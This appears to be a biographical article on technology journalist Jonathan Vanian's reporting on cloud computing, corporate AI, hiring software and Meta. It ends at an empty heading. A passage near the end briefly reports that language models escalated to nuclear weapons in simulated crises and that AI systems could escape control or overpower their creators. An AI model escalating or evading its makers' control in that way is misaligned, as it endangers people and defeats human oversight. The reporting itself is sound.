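# Jonathan Vanian: technology reporting at Gigaom, Fortune and CNBC

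## From Gigaom to Fortune: reporting on cloud computing and business technology

Jonathan Vanian is an American technology journalist. He reported for the technology news site Gigaom until it closed in March 2015, and the business magazine Fortune hired him the next month. He covered business technology and later artificial intelligence there until mid-2022. He then became a technology reporter at the business news network CNBC, where he often writes about Meta, the owner of Facebook.

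Vanian works as a reporter, not an advocate, so most of the opinions in his stories are those of the people he interviews. His own opinions tend to appear in an adverb or an aside and, in later years, in the newsletters he wrote about AI.

At Fortune, Vanian first covered the hardware, software and services that organisations buy, which Fortune calls "enterprise technology" or "business technology". Much of this coverage concerned cloud computing, in which a company rents processing power and storage over the internet from a supplier such as Amazon instead of running its own machines.

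### How Gigaom closed

The technology reporter Om Malik founded Gigaom in 2006. By 2015 it had roughly 22 editors and writers and 6.4 million viewers a month, according to the nonprofit journalism institute Poynter (2015). The Columbia Journalism Review's *Exit interview* (2015) put the whole company's staff at more than 70 and noted that Malik had announced $8 million in venture capital the year before.

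On 9 March 2015, Gigaom's managers announced in a final post that the company could not pay its creditors in full, that those creditors had rights to all its assets as collateral, and that all operations had ceased. Every employee lost their job. Mathew Ingram, a senior writer at the site, told Poynter that the staff had always known Gigaom was losing money, but after eight years of losses nobody expected it to shut down overnight.

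Gigaom's income came from research, news and expensive technology conferences. According to Ingram, news earned the least and was useful to the company because it attracted people who might then pay for a conference. That worked until other publishers noticed that conferences made money and started their own, which pushed ticket prices down. CJR mentioned a suspicion that dependence on venture capital had pressured the company to expand too far, but added that the details of the collapse were still unknown.

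Vanian's work at Gigaom is hard to trace because, as Ingram notes in *A tip for media companies*, the site still exists but its archive is no longer online. A company called Knowingly bought the name and content and relaunched the site in August 2015. At least one story with Vanian's byline survives in an archived copy. It was published on 4 March 2015, five days before Gigaom closed, and covers the San Francisco startup Docker's purchase of SocketPlane, a small networking company. So he was covering enterprise technology before Fortune hired him to do so. His start date at Gigaom is not established.

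### Fortune's six hires

Fortune announced on 8 April 2015 that it had hired six of Gigaom's journalists. Nusca (2015), in *Fortune bulks up on technology coverage, hires 6 Gigaom veterans*, gave their subjects and printed the staff memo that said where each would work:

| Journalist | Subject | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Stacey Higginbotham | Internet of things (everyday objects with network connections) | Austin |
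| Barb Darrow | Cloud computing | Boston |
| Katie Fehrenbacher | Energy technology | San Francisco |
| Mathew Ingram | Media and the social web | Toronto |
| Jeff John Roberts | Technology law and policy | New York |
| Jonathan Vanian | Business technology | San Francisco |

The evening before, Poynter (2015) had reported from unnamed sources that the hires would make up roughly one third of Gigaom's editorial staff. Poynter's earlier story had counted 22 editors and writers, so six hires would be closer to a quarter. Nusca listed eleven people already on Fortune's technology team, including himself and Adam Lashinsky, the assistant managing editor who led it. Excluding those two, the team grew from nine writers to fifteen in a day.

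Alan Murray, Fortune's editor, explained the decision in a memo to staff that day. He argued that a connected group of technologies, including cloud computing, machine learning, robotics and sensors, was remaking business, and that readers increasingly knew they had to master them or lose out to competitors who did. Fortune was also in a position to expand. Murray reported just under 17 million visitors in March 2015, more than double the figure for June 2014, when Fortune.com launched as a separate site. The figures are his own, from a memo meant to cheer the staff, but they explain the timing.

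Two weeks later, Murray (2015) told readers in *Fortune's tech coverage* that Gigaom's collapse was an unfortunate surprise that had become an opportunity for Fortune. He wrote that technological change concerned every industry and every executive, not only the technology industry and the people who ran a company's computers. That is a fair description of the job Vanian was taking on, which was to explain servers and software to readers who would have to pay for them but might not understand them. Murray also promised to guide those readers in print, on the web and at conferences, a business whose overcrowding Ingram blamed for Gigaom's troubles.

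In the announcement, Nusca also promised more coverage of machine learning and artificial intelligence. None of the six had AI as an assigned subject in 2015.

### The Docker stories

Six days after the announcement, Vanian (2015) wrote *Docker, a cloud ‘container’ company, raises $95 million*, about the startup he had covered in his last week at Gigaom.

Docker's product was the software container, which packages a program with the other code and settings it depends on so that it behaves the same way wherever it runs. This addresses an old problem in computing: a program that runs well on its author's laptop may fail on a company's server because the server has different code or settings.

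Virtual machines, an older technique, also keep programs apart, but each one simulates a complete computer with its own operating system. Containers on the same server are isolated from one another but share the core of a single operating system, so ten applications in containers don't need the ten extra operating systems that ten virtual machines would. This sharing explains Vanian's point that containers need less processing power, which matters to anyone paying for a data centre. He was somewhat cautious about the claimed benefits, writing that the technology "supposedly" made software development and data centres more efficient.

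Insight Venture Partners led a $95 million funding round for Docker, with Goldman Sachs, Coatue Management and Northern Trust among the new investors. Docker's chief executive, Ben Golub, would not tell Vanian what the company was worth, but a source familiar with the deal put its value at about $1 billion, including the new money. Docker's previous round, seven months earlier, had reportedly valued it at $400 million.

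Docker was now worth two and a half times as much, though it had little revenue. Its core software was open source, so anyone could use it for free. A paid version, which companies could run behind their own firewalls, was still in testing with 15 corporate customers. Golub planned to win over developers first and expected their managers to pay later. He told Vanian that for that year investors were "more concerned with broad-based adoption than heavy monetization". Docker's well-known users included the BBC, Spotify, Yelp and Goldman Sachs, which was also a new investor in the company.

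Two days later, Vanian (2015) returned to the question in *Why Docker and its ‘containers’ are hot with investors*. He put it to Jeff Horing, a managing director of Insight, who answered "Momentum". Horing said Docker sold to businesses, but people were adopting it as fast as a consumer product. Docker reported 300 million downloads and had formed partnerships with Microsoft, Red Hat and Amazon's cloud business.

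Vanian then asked Horing whether Docker was the corporate version of Twitter. Insight had earlier led a $100 million investment in Twitter at a valuation of $1 billion, which surprised people in the industry because Twitter made very little money at the time. Horing allowed "a little bit of an analogy", but said Docker had a clearer way to make money, by selling paid accounts with features such as added security. He conceded that giving the core product away made the business model riskier.

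Vanian also asked about VMware, the established seller of virtual machines, which some analysts thought had the most to lose. Horing thought there was room for both. He compared the situation to that of MongoDB, a younger database company that sold a commercial version of open-source software. He thought MongoDB was probably taking some growth from Oracle, but too little for Oracle to worry about.

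Horing's firm had just led the round, so he was not a neutral judge of whether it was wise, and Vanian quoted nobody outside the deal by name. The doubts in the article are Vanian's own. He pointed out near the top that Docker had yet to find a sustainable way to make money, judged open-source companies "definitely more risky" than those with proprietary technology, and ended on "that pesky revenue issue". But he accepted Horing's view that the market could hold both Docker and VMware.

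Two months later Vanian and Darrow co-wrote *Why it makes sense for Microsoft to buy hot cloud startup Docker*. Microsoft never bought Docker, which sold its enterprise business to the cloud company Mirantis in November 2019 and kept its developer tools.

### The rest of the beat

Docker was one of many companies Vanian covered. One page of Fortune's *Data centers* index lists fifteen stories from June 2015. Vanian wrote or co-wrote eleven of them, and Darrow and Fehrenbacher wrote three of the other four. Within three months of being hired, former Gigaom staff had therefore written or co-written fourteen of the fifteen stories on the page.

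Some of Vanian's eleven articles are trade news, such as an executive leaving HP or VMware paying to settle accusations of over-billing. Others cover broader subjects. On 19 June he wrote about the Russian law that requires companies to store Russians' personal data on servers inside the country, under a headline that put the possible cost to Russia in the billions. Three days later he explained why Google, IBM and Intel were backing container technology, a niche he had described in April as "suddenly trendy".

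Vanian covered Facebook as a builder of data centres. *Facebook Continues Its Push to Change the Data Center Industry* (Vanian, 2016), published on 8 November 2016, describes the company's attempt to influence how the rest of the industry works. A photograph with the story shows the enormous fans that draw in outside air to cool Facebook's servers. In winter, when the temperature outside can fall to -30 degrees, heat from the servers warms the building instead. Data centres came up again when Vanian covered the company, by then called Meta, for CNBC.

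By 2018 Vanian's coverage of enterprise technology extended to finance. The profile *Jonathan Vanian* on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources, reproduces the opening of his 5 February story that year about a cybersecurity package from Apple and Cisco. The professional services firm Aon would review a customer's security, and the insurer Allianz would offer discounted insurance against cyber attacks. The discount applied only to customers who used certain Apple and Cisco products, so the offer was also a way for the two companies to sell equipment.

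Vanian often reported on the stock market. In the first week of October 2018, his Fortune headlines covered a collapse in the shares of the server maker Super Micro after a report alleged Chinese hacking and, the next day, a 94% rise in Elastic's shares on their first day of trading. Elastic makes search software and, like Docker, had built its business around an open-source product. Investors were evidently still willing to buy shares in such companies despite the doubts of 2015.

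Then on 28 November, Vanian was in Las Vegas for the annual conference of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, who later ran all of Amazon, spoke for nearly three hours. Vanian's account included Jassy's remarks about Oracle, a competitor, and an AI-powered toy race car that Amazon was offering to developers. By then, AI was part of Vanian's beat as another product for cloud companies to sell.

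He was fairly consistently skeptical of that kind of selling. Introducing a panel on AI, blockchain, 5G and virtual reality at a Fortune conference in July 2019, he said that vendors had no doubt inundated executives with pitches for all four, and that big technology projects often fail and leave managers disillusioned. His use of "supposedly" in the first Docker story reflects the same skepticism.

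### How much he wrote

The index of his work on Fortune's website runs to 100 pages of about 15 items each, or some 1,500 in all, but the true total is higher. Page 99 of Fortune's *Jonathan Vanian* has stories on the events of summer 2016, including Dell's acquisition of the storage company EMC and plans to broadcast the Rio Olympics in virtual reality. The index must therefore omit more than a year of earlier work, including both Docker stories and everything from June 2015. The round number of pages also suggests that the website limits how many it displays.

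A count of this sort is a poor measure of effort, since it gives a short item the same weight as a long interview and includes stories he shared with colleagues, but it does indicate his pace. Page 53 of Fortune's *Jonathan Vanian* lists 15 items from 24 January to 6 February 2018, a period of ten working days. Three concern Dell's plans for a stock market listing or a deal with VMware, and another covers an emergency Windows update that disabled Intel's fix for Spectre, a security flaw in its chips. He was plainly covering the day's technology news beyond his enterprise beat too, as other items concern reviews of Apple's HomePod speaker, flight-delay notices from Google and the arrival of YouTube's television service on Roku devices.

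Judging by the page numbers, his pace slowed from roughly 40 items a month to about 15. He filled about 46 pages between summer 2016 and early February 2018, and the next 52 pages cover the period to mid-2022. During that later period he also took on Eye on A.I., Fortune's newsletter about artificial intelligence and business.

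## Writing about artificial intelligence for Fortune, 2019 to 2022

Vanian doubted the marketing of AI before he had a newsletter about it. In June 2017, he covered a panel in San Francisco that marked the 50th Turing Award, a prize for advances in computer science. In *Beware the Hype of Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2017) wrote that AI had made great strides but had generated much hype about what it could currently do. Michael Jordan, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, told the audience there was "way too much" hype.

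### The newsletter

On 26 March 2019, Vanian introduced himself in *Eye on A.I.* (Vanian, 2019) as the curator of Fortune's new weekly newsletter. He promised to show readers where AI excelled and where it failed, and to explain terms such as machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. He also wrote that he had covered business and technology for nearly a decade, so he must have started around 2009 or 2010, several years before Fortune hired him.

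A typical edition opened with a short signed essay, often based on one survey or interview. The rest contained summaries of other outlets' news, a list of executives changing jobs, notes on research papers and a closing item headed "Brain Food". Vanian usually gave his own opinion only in the last lines of the essay.

Vanian soon shared the work on *Eye on AI* with Jeremy Kahn, another Fortune journalist. Fortune lists a joint edition on 17 September 2019, and by late October each was writing editions alone. Fortune's index of *Eye on AI* lists 15 editions from 10 August to 10 November 2021. Vanian wrote eight, Kahn wrote six, and they wrote one together.

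Vanian's last edition of the newsletter appeared on 24 May 2022. He thanked readers for "an incredible past two years", although he had introduced himself more than three years earlier, and left the newsletter to Kahn. His byline continued to appear at Fortune until 7 July. His newsletter work came just before chatbots made AI a mass product, as OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### Companies that could not make AI pay

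In the March 2019 edition, Vanian reported from MARS, an annual invitation-only conference on machine learning, automation, robotics and space held by Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. More than 200 scientists and technologists had met in Palm Springs the week before. Daphne Koller, a co-founder of the online learning company Coursera, told them that new ways of analysing data would spread further into the biological sciences. Vanian extended the prediction to healthcare, finance and every other industry that uses data, though he described this as a hope.

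Offstage, researchers and executives told Vanian they were concerned about AI's recent problems. He gave the example of facial-recognition software that works better on lighter skin because some ethnic groups are underrepresented in its training data. He concluded that the experts were still hopeful but as perplexed as "us civilians" about how to solve such problems. He also wrote that AI would "supposedly" bring benefits, using the same word he had used about Docker's containers four years earlier.

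Further down in the newsletter, he relayed the trade publication DevOps.com's view that chatbots could handle only the simplest questions. That view has become outdated. In May 2026, Beatrice Nolan's edition of the same newsletter ran under a headline about chatbots becoming mental health tools before they were ready.

Surveys gave Vanian firmer material on whether AI was worth the money. Vanian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hype Meets Reality*, published on 2 July, reported on 400 executives whose companies already had AI projects under way. The consulting firm KPMG had asked them when they expected a significant return on investment, and their answers had changed a great deal in a year:

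| Expected wait for a significant return | 2018 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or less | 62% | 47% |
| Three to five years | 28% | 51% |

Brad Fisher, a KPMG partner, compared AI with "big data", an earlier enthusiasm for collecting huge amounts of data. Some companies had spent as much as $60 million on equipment before deciding what it was for, and the data "just sat there". Fisher thought executives had learned from this and now chose a use first, such as forecasting revenue. Vanian concluded that the euphoria was fading and that "hard work and patience" would have to follow.

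In October he reported on a survey of nearly 2,500 executives by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. Seven in ten companies reported little or no impact from AI so far. Even among companies that had invested significantly in it, 40% had seen no business gains. A project counted as valuable if it raised sales, cut costs or created a new product.

Shervin Khodabandeh, a managing director at the consulting group, blamed the way companies organised the work. He said other executives tended to neglect projects chosen by the head of information technology. The successful companies put business managers in charge, had them pick a process to change and only then let data scientists choose the tools. Vanian's *Why Most Companies Are Failing at Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opened with the claim that most companies using AI had yet to gain "any value" from it, which is stronger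 than "little to no impact".

KPMG and Boston Consulting Group both sell advice on such projects, and the only person Vanian quoted in each essay worked for the firm in question. The surveys can show that companies were disappointed, but Khodabandeh's explanation also promotes consultants' services.

In *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020*, Vanian (2021) reported that companies had put about as much time and money into AI during the first year of the pandemic as before it, although forecasters had expected an increase. Five months later, *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* (Vanian, 2021) looked back at the high expectations of 2016. Its title indicates that he thought there had been no "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding dry up.

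His final edition described a paper by researchers at Oxford and Strathclyde on tasks such as predicting which insurance customers will file claims. Simpler statistical methods seemed to do as well on data in rows and columns as deep learning, the technique behind most of the excitement. His advice to be patient has held up fairly well. According to a March 2026 headline on Sheryl Estrada's Fortune newsletter, finance chiefs believed AI was paying off but researchers were not yet sure.

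### Cancelled projects and the risks of data

By early 2021 Vanian was writing about companies that held back from AI because they feared it might do harm. Vanian (2021) wrote *Why companies are thinking twice about using artificial intelligence* in response to the attack on the US Capitol that January. Alex Spinelli, chief technologist at the business software company LivePerson, told him that the technology used to target advertisements also helps people spread propaganda. Spinelli had cancelled AI projects at LivePerson and at earlier employers because the projects analysed customers' data to predict behaviour, and he believed people should approve how their data is used.

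Companies also held back products because of concerns about bias. In 2018 the researchers Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini published a paper on bias in facial-recognition software. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Accenture's work on responsible AI, said cosmetics companies then paused plans for software that would show customers how makeup would look on them, fearing it would discriminate against Black women. In 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon barred the police from using their facial-recognition products.

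Vanian also covered Gebru's departure from Google, which she accused of censoring her research on the bias and electricity use of language software. Miriam Vogel, head of EqualAI, a nonprofit that helps companies deal with bias, said people were shocked that such a respected researcher's job could be at risk. Vanian added his own opinion that Google's missteps contradicted its position as a leader in AI ethics.

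Apart from the three public bans, the article has little evidence that companies in general were thinking twice. Spinelli would not name his earlier employers, Chowdhury named no clients, and nobody said how many projects had stopped. LivePerson was also a member of Vogel's organisation, so two of the main sources were connected. Vanian did include the case against his headline, from Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at a Santa Clara University centre: "The fear of going out of business trumps the fear of discrimination."

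Nine days later, Vanian turned the same concerns into advice for managers. In *Using A.I. can be risky business*, Vanian (2021) argued that user data could also be a liability, though companies had long assumed that more of it meant better AI and an advantage over competitors. He pointed to laws in Europe and California that imposed heavy fines for mishandling data, including for failing to protect it from hackers.

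Vanian's main source was Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. Raskin compared the moment to when scientists began to treat rising seas and other separate problems as a single problem, climate change. He thought the public might come to see misinformation and surveillance the same way, and he wanted companies to add AI to their existing risk assessments. Vanian added dryly that "it can be difficult to run a successful business during a civil war."

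The case of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition startup, supports the legal part of the argument. According to the February 2021 edition, Canadian officials had declared the company's software illegal. By Vanian's last edition, in May 2022, the British data regulator had ordered the company to delete its photographs of UK residents and pay more than $9 million.

He also covered security in other editions. In August 2021 he wrote about Microsoft and Twitter offering bug bounties, or payments to outsiders who find flaws in their AI. In May 2022 he wrote about the difficulty of using AI to repel hackers.

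### Jobs and hiring

Apart from company profits, Vanian's best-known subject was probably how AI might take people's jobs or keep them from getting hired. His piece of 9 October 2019 on African-American workers ran in Data Sheet, Fortune's daily technology newsletter, rather than in Eye on A.I. It followed a study by the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated that automation could displace 23.1% of African Americans' jobs and 22.4% of white workers' jobs by 2030.

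In *A.I.'s Negative Impact on African-American Workers*, Vanian (2019) acknowledged that the racial gap in predicted job losses was small but pointed out that it came to 132,000 jobs. That is about 3% of the 4.5 million jobs at risk for African Americans, so nearly all the predicted loss would happen even if both groups faced the same rate. McKinsey explained that African Americans are overrepresented in support roles that automation is likely to affect, such as truck driving, food service and office work. An earlier McKinsey report had found that Hispanic and Latino workers could suffer more.

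The figures come from a scenario for 2030, so they cannot be checked yet. Vanian quoted no worker or outside economist. He used the study to question employers, writing that businesses often claim AI will assist people instead of replacing them, but "it's a lot more complicated than they let on."

He returned to the topic in raceAhead, Ellen McGirt's Fortune newsletter on race and business. In *Whose bodies do we see?* (McGirt and Vanian, 2021), he described new research on a grim future for Black and Latino workers as AI spread. In 2022 he and McGirt shared bylines on subjects that often had little to do with AI. Fortune lists joint pieces from that February on company boards and on the narrow pool from which technology companies recruit. Later pieces covered violence against Asian Americans, the "model minority" myth, bias in hiring and business leaders' response to gun violence.

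His coverage of hiring software combined his interests in bias and regulation. In early November 2021 New York's city council passed a bill requiring companies that sold AI hiring tools to have outsiders audit the tools for discrimination, including against women and people of colour. Employers would have to tell applicants in the city that they were using such a tool and what personal information it considered.

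For *A.I. hiring software faces a regulatory reckoning* (2021), Vanian interviewed Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University. She called the bill a "big deal" because no American government had yet tried to regulate automated hiring decisions in this way. Illinois had a law, but it covered only software that analyses video interviews.

Stoyanovich thought software could usefully sort large numbers of applications and might, for instance, recognise that a veteran had experience of managing crises. She doubted video analysis, which is meant to read personality from faces and voices, because nobody knew whether it predicted job performance. She wondered whether some products were "random noise" that vendors called AI to charge more. She also wanted the audits to cover age and disability, which the bill left out.

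In July 2019 Vanian had summarised an essay that supported her suspicion about the label. It was by Mike Mallazo, a former employee of Dynamic Yield, a startup that McDonald's bought for $300 million. Mallazo wrote that the startup did not really use AI but had given up resisting the term because reporters, analysts and customers kept applying it.

In November 2021, Vanian wrote that the New York bill could have major repercussions nationwide. The bill soon became law, and on 10 December McGirt and Vanian (2021) warned in *A new law governing the use of A.I. in hiring* that it might lead to lawsuits. The national repercussions have been limited so far. As the EU's AI Act came into force, a writer for the labour law blog OnLabor compared the United States with Europe and said that the United States had yet to adopt a comprehensive system for AI hiring and that doing so would not be easy.

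### OpenAI, Musk and Washington

Several of Vanian's pieces are about who can afford the large amounts of computing power and data that AI needs. On 3 October 2019, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a technology conference in San Francisco that the research group would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Microsoft had promised it $1 billion that July. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) called that sum "petty cash" beside what OpenAI thought it needed. For comparison, he noted that the charity United Way said it raised $4.6 billion a year.

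OpenAI had created a for-profit company in March 2019 to attract that money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, said the expense came from the computing needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-like ability across many kinds of task.

Vanian was doubtful about the goal of AGI. He called it "the stuff out of science fiction novels" and wrote that several experts, whom he didn't name, thought it was at least decades away. He also cited the Berkeley professor Ben Recht, who had described OpenAI to Kahn as a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

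Altman was right about the money. OpenAI later wrote, in a statement quoted by the economist Brad DeLong, that it "once again" needed more capital than it had imagined. It added that investors providing that much money wanted conventional shares and a less unusual company structure. The arrangement Vanian had explained in 2019 had therefore become an obstacle to raising funds.

A special edition on 28 April 2022 covered control over AI at established companies. Twitter had just accepted a $44 billion takeover bid from Elon Musk, who planned to publish its algorithm so that people could check whether it secretly manipulated what they saw. In *How Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are trying to reshape A.I.'s future*, a Twitter technologist told Vanian (2022) that the company used "a web of interconnected systems" rather than a single algorithm. Publishing one model would explain little without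 the data that went into it and the changes made to that data.

Vanian concluded that Musk was really trying to explain how deep-learning systems make decisions, a problem with no practical solution, and that this could prove as hard as sending people to Mars. That conclusion goes a little too far, because Musk said he wanted to expose hidden manipulation. Published code could show a rule that favours certain accounts even if the models around it remained hard to interpret.

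The other half of the edition was about Meta, which wanted AI that could choose relevant advertisements with less personal data after Apple's privacy changes had made Meta's advertising tools less accurate. Vanian thought success could matter to many businesses that had assumed more data makes better AI. Meta's ambitions for AI soon went well beyond advertising. By July 2025, Goldman (2025) was asking in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'* why Zuckerberg's pitch for superintelligence felt so underwhelming.

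In his last edition, *U.S. supremacy in A.I. may hinge on these proposed policies*, Vanian (2022) wrote about a federal proposal to address the concentration of data and computing in a few companies. A task force set up by the Biden administration had just recommended giving American businesses and universities wider access to both, partly to compete with China. One member, Daniela Braga, who ran the startup Defined.ai, told Vanian she hoped for a marketplace where companies would pay to use data on subjects such as health, energy and climate, with discounts for those that contributed their own.

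Braga said big technology companies had done much to advance AI, and that some people thought the country needed them to stay ahead of China. But she said they also shut out smaller competitors like hers and "really eat our lunch today". Vanian noted that it was unclear which agency would run the marketplace. He took no side and asked readers to send Kahn their ideas.

### Nuclear war and extinction

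Vanian's newsletter mentioned extinction in connection with nuclear weapons. On 25 June 2019 he interviewed Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, winner of the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. *Worrying About Artificial Intelligence Starting a Nuclear War* (Vanian, 2019) described two ways she thought AI could lead to an unintended war. Hackers might break into AI systems used in nuclear programmes, or a deepfake, a realistic video altered by computer, might convince a government of a threat that did not exist.

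Fihn wanted technology companies to help reduce "the threat of extinction" and was planning a private meeting with them and nuclear experts. She said Microsoft and Google's DeepMind were interested, but both declined to comment to Fortune. She did not want restrictions on AI. She conceded that secrecy made it hard to know whether nuclear programmes used AI at all, and asked whether "our imagination" was "going wild".

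The worry has since become more common, and more people now imagine the AI itself choosing to attack. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) cited a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but argued that the fear of AI launching the weapons distracts from more realistic threats. Fihn's deepfake works by fooling people, so it is closer to Singer's view than to the popular fear of an AI choosing to attack.

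She describes people misusing AI or being deceived by it, not an AI system escaping its makers' control. Vanian does not discuss that danger in his pieces on company profits, hiring and OpenAI's funding either, though he may have raised it in the many other editions he wrote. Kahn is listed in Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I.* index as the author of the 27 January 2022 edition, which covered OpenAI's work on the "alignment problem", the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend.

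By February 2026 the subject had reached Fortune's general coverage, which noted that talk of human extinction, once reserved for nuclear weapons, was increasingly about AI (Fortune, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that AI systems could overpower their creators. He said he believed the heads of the main AI companies wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

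## Covering Meta at Fortune and CNBC

Vanian's last large project at Fortune was about Meta. In June 2022, he and Kahn, his partner on the AI newsletter, published three features in under two weeks on the company's move into the metaverse. Meta had made these shared virtual worlds its main goal the previous October, when it changed its name from Facebook.

### Disarray as Sandberg left

Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer for 14 years, announced her resignation on 1 June. *Current and former Meta staffers describe confusion, disarray and declining confidence* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022) came out early the next morning, so Kahn and Vanian must have done most of the work before the announcement.

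They had interviewed more than a dozen people who had left since the name change. The former executives all asked for anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or did not want to alienate such a powerful company. One said many people were confused about what they were supposed to work on. Engineers were rushing to join metaverse projects, where they expected money and attention, while sales staff had to prepare for metaverse advertising that nobody would want for five years.

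Some were also uneasy about who was in charge. Business Insider had counted 18 senior departures in 2021. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, had taken over much of Sandberg's public role, and some former employees worried that he knew little about technology or advertising.

Current employees were less pessimistic. Blind, an anonymous messaging app for employees, ran two surveys for Fortune, each of just over 1,000 verified Meta staff in the United States. About 58% were confident that Meta would succeed in the metaverse, and 70% thought it could increase revenue despite new privacy rules from Apple and Google. Confidence in Zuckerberg's leadership had fallen over the previous year for 33%, risen for 27% and stayed the same for 40%.

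The "declining confidence in Mark Zuckerberg" in the headline refers to a gap of six percentage points, and two thirds of the staff surveyed were at least as confident as before. The headline was harsher than the article, in which Kahn and Vanian called employees "ambivalent" and said most would give Zuckerberg the benefit of the doubt.

Meta declined to comment on personnel or culture. On its finances, a spokesperson pointed to Zuckerberg's confident remarks to investors in April. Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that people's doubts about the metaverse were a sign he was right to pursue it. Kahn and Vanian wrote that "such solipsistic logic could justify almost any project".

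### The $10 billion hit to advertising

The second feature, *Meta's $10 billion problem* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022), appeared on 10 June and examined how Meta would pay for all this. It drew on a broader range of sources: dozens of recently departed senior executives, several current ones, outside analysts and Nicola Mendelsohn, who ran Meta's relations with advertisers and gave an on-the-record interview.

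The problem began on 26 April 2021, when Apple started requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, Meta had relied heavily on the Pixel, a piece of code that advertisers put on their sites. Meta used it to see when someone who had seen an advertisement later visited the advertiser's site and what that person did there. Under Apple's policy, Meta still received much of this information about people who refused tracking, but could only analyse them in groups. That made it harder to choose the right advertisement for each person and to prove that it had led to a sale.

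Meta's chief financial officer, Dave Wehner, estimated that Apple's change would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. First-quarter revenue grew 6.6%, the slowest rate in Meta's decade as a public company, and its shares had lost almost 40% of their value since the name change.

Meta filled the gaps in its data with statistical models, and advertisers disagreed about whether to trust them. Tyler Horner of the marketing firm Within said Meta was assuming that people who refuse tracking behave like similar people who accept it, even though refusing suggests that they differ. Meta answered that it checked the models against grouped data from people who had refused. By its own estimate, it had been missing about 15% of sales after Apple's change and had since reduced that to about 8%. Meta would not tell Fortune what share of advertisers used its main replacement tool.

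TikTok was a second threat. A third of American teenagers in a Piper Sandler survey named it their favourite social media app, against 22% for Instagram. To compete, Meta planned to use AI to recommend more posts from strangers. Kahn and Vanian pointed out that critics had blamed an earlier version of that approach for spreading misinformation. Meta said its safeguards would stay in place.

The main finding was that Meta needed its advertising business to pay for the metaverse, which Zuckerberg did not expect to become exciting until the 2030s. He wanted to talk about it on the April earnings call, but analysts' first two questions were about short videos and how much Meta needed to spend on AI.

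The short-term worry proved right within weeks, when Meta reported on 27 July that quarterly revenue had fallen 1% to $28.8 billion. MPR News (2022) described the decline as Meta's first ever, and the strong dollar contributed to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) reported for Fortune that Meta's headset and glasses division, Reality Labs, lost $2.8 billion that quarter.

The longer-term worry did not come true. Meta (2025) reported revenue of $47.5 billion for the same quarter of 2025, about 65% more than three years earlier. Advertising had recovered enough to pay for Reality Labs' even larger loss of $4.5 billion that quarter.

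### The man in charge of the metaverse

Vanian is listed first only on the third feature, *Meet the Meta executive tasked with bringing Mark Zuckerberg's high-stakes metaverse vision* (Vanian and Kahn, 2022), published on 13 June. It profiles Vishal Shah, who had moved from Instagram to run Meta's metaverse work, and draws on an interview with him and information from former executives and safety staff.

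Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual reality app, had 300,000 monthly users, while Mendelsohn said 3.6 billion people used the company's services. Users had built about 10,000 virtual spaces in the app, compared with about 30 million on Roblox, a gaming platform that had started years earlier. Meta had not set a date for the metaverse to bring in revenue. Shah compared the metaverse to the early smartphone, which existed for several years before anyone could imagine an app like Uber.

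A former advertising executive gave a more commercial reason for the project. Facebook reaches most people through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, which is why Apple's privacy change could hurt it so badly. If Meta owned the next platform, it would set the rules. It could hardly enter the market through acquisitions, because regulators were already suing over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

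Vanian and Kahn then asked who would police people's behaviour there. In May the advocacy group SumOfUs had reported that other users' avatars sexually assaulted the avatar of one of its researchers in Horizon Worlds. Meta said it did not allow such behaviour and pointed to a default setting that keeps strangers' avatars about four feet away.

A Fortune reporter asked Shah whether Meta's software might recommend a popular anti-vaccine group to other users. Shah did not answer directly. He said Meta had a team working on such problems but would not listen in on everyone, just as nobody would want an authority figure in every home. He added that Meta would try not to make harmful things easy to find for people who weren't looking for them. Whether it can do that depends on how its recommendations work.

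### From Fortune to CNBC

Vanian's last listed story for Fortune, on 7 July 2022, was about Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company. He and Kahn had investigated the company that January in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk's mysterious brain chip startup* (2022). Half a dozen former employees described intense pressure and a chief executive who was rarely there. Only two of Musk's eight co-founders remained. Musk and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

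In the July story, *Elon Musk claims Neuralink's brain implants will 'save' memories like photos*, Kahn, Vanian and Khan (2022) tested five of Musk's claims. They thought implants that restored movement after spinal injuries were "well within reach". They were less convinced about treating Parkinson's disease, because Neuralink's electrodes sat too near the surface of the brain for deep brain stimulation, the existing kind of treatment.

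Musk also claimed that implants would keep people from being left behind by superintelligent AI. The reporters answered that such AI "remains science fiction" and that many computer scientists thought it was at least a few decades away. They added that an implant that sends information both ways could just as easily let machines control people. The second answer is stronger because it does not depend on a forecast. In it, Vanian and his co-writers also briefly raised the danger of AI overpowering people, which his pieces on company profits and hiring had not covered. Three years later, when Meta reported its results, Zuckerberg said he was excited to build "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world".

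Fortune now calls Vanian a former reporter, and an undated Qwoted profile lists him as "Tech Reporter at CNBC". He probably moved in the summer of 2022, but the exact date is unclear, as is whether he was still at CNBC in late 2026.

### Social media companies as businesses

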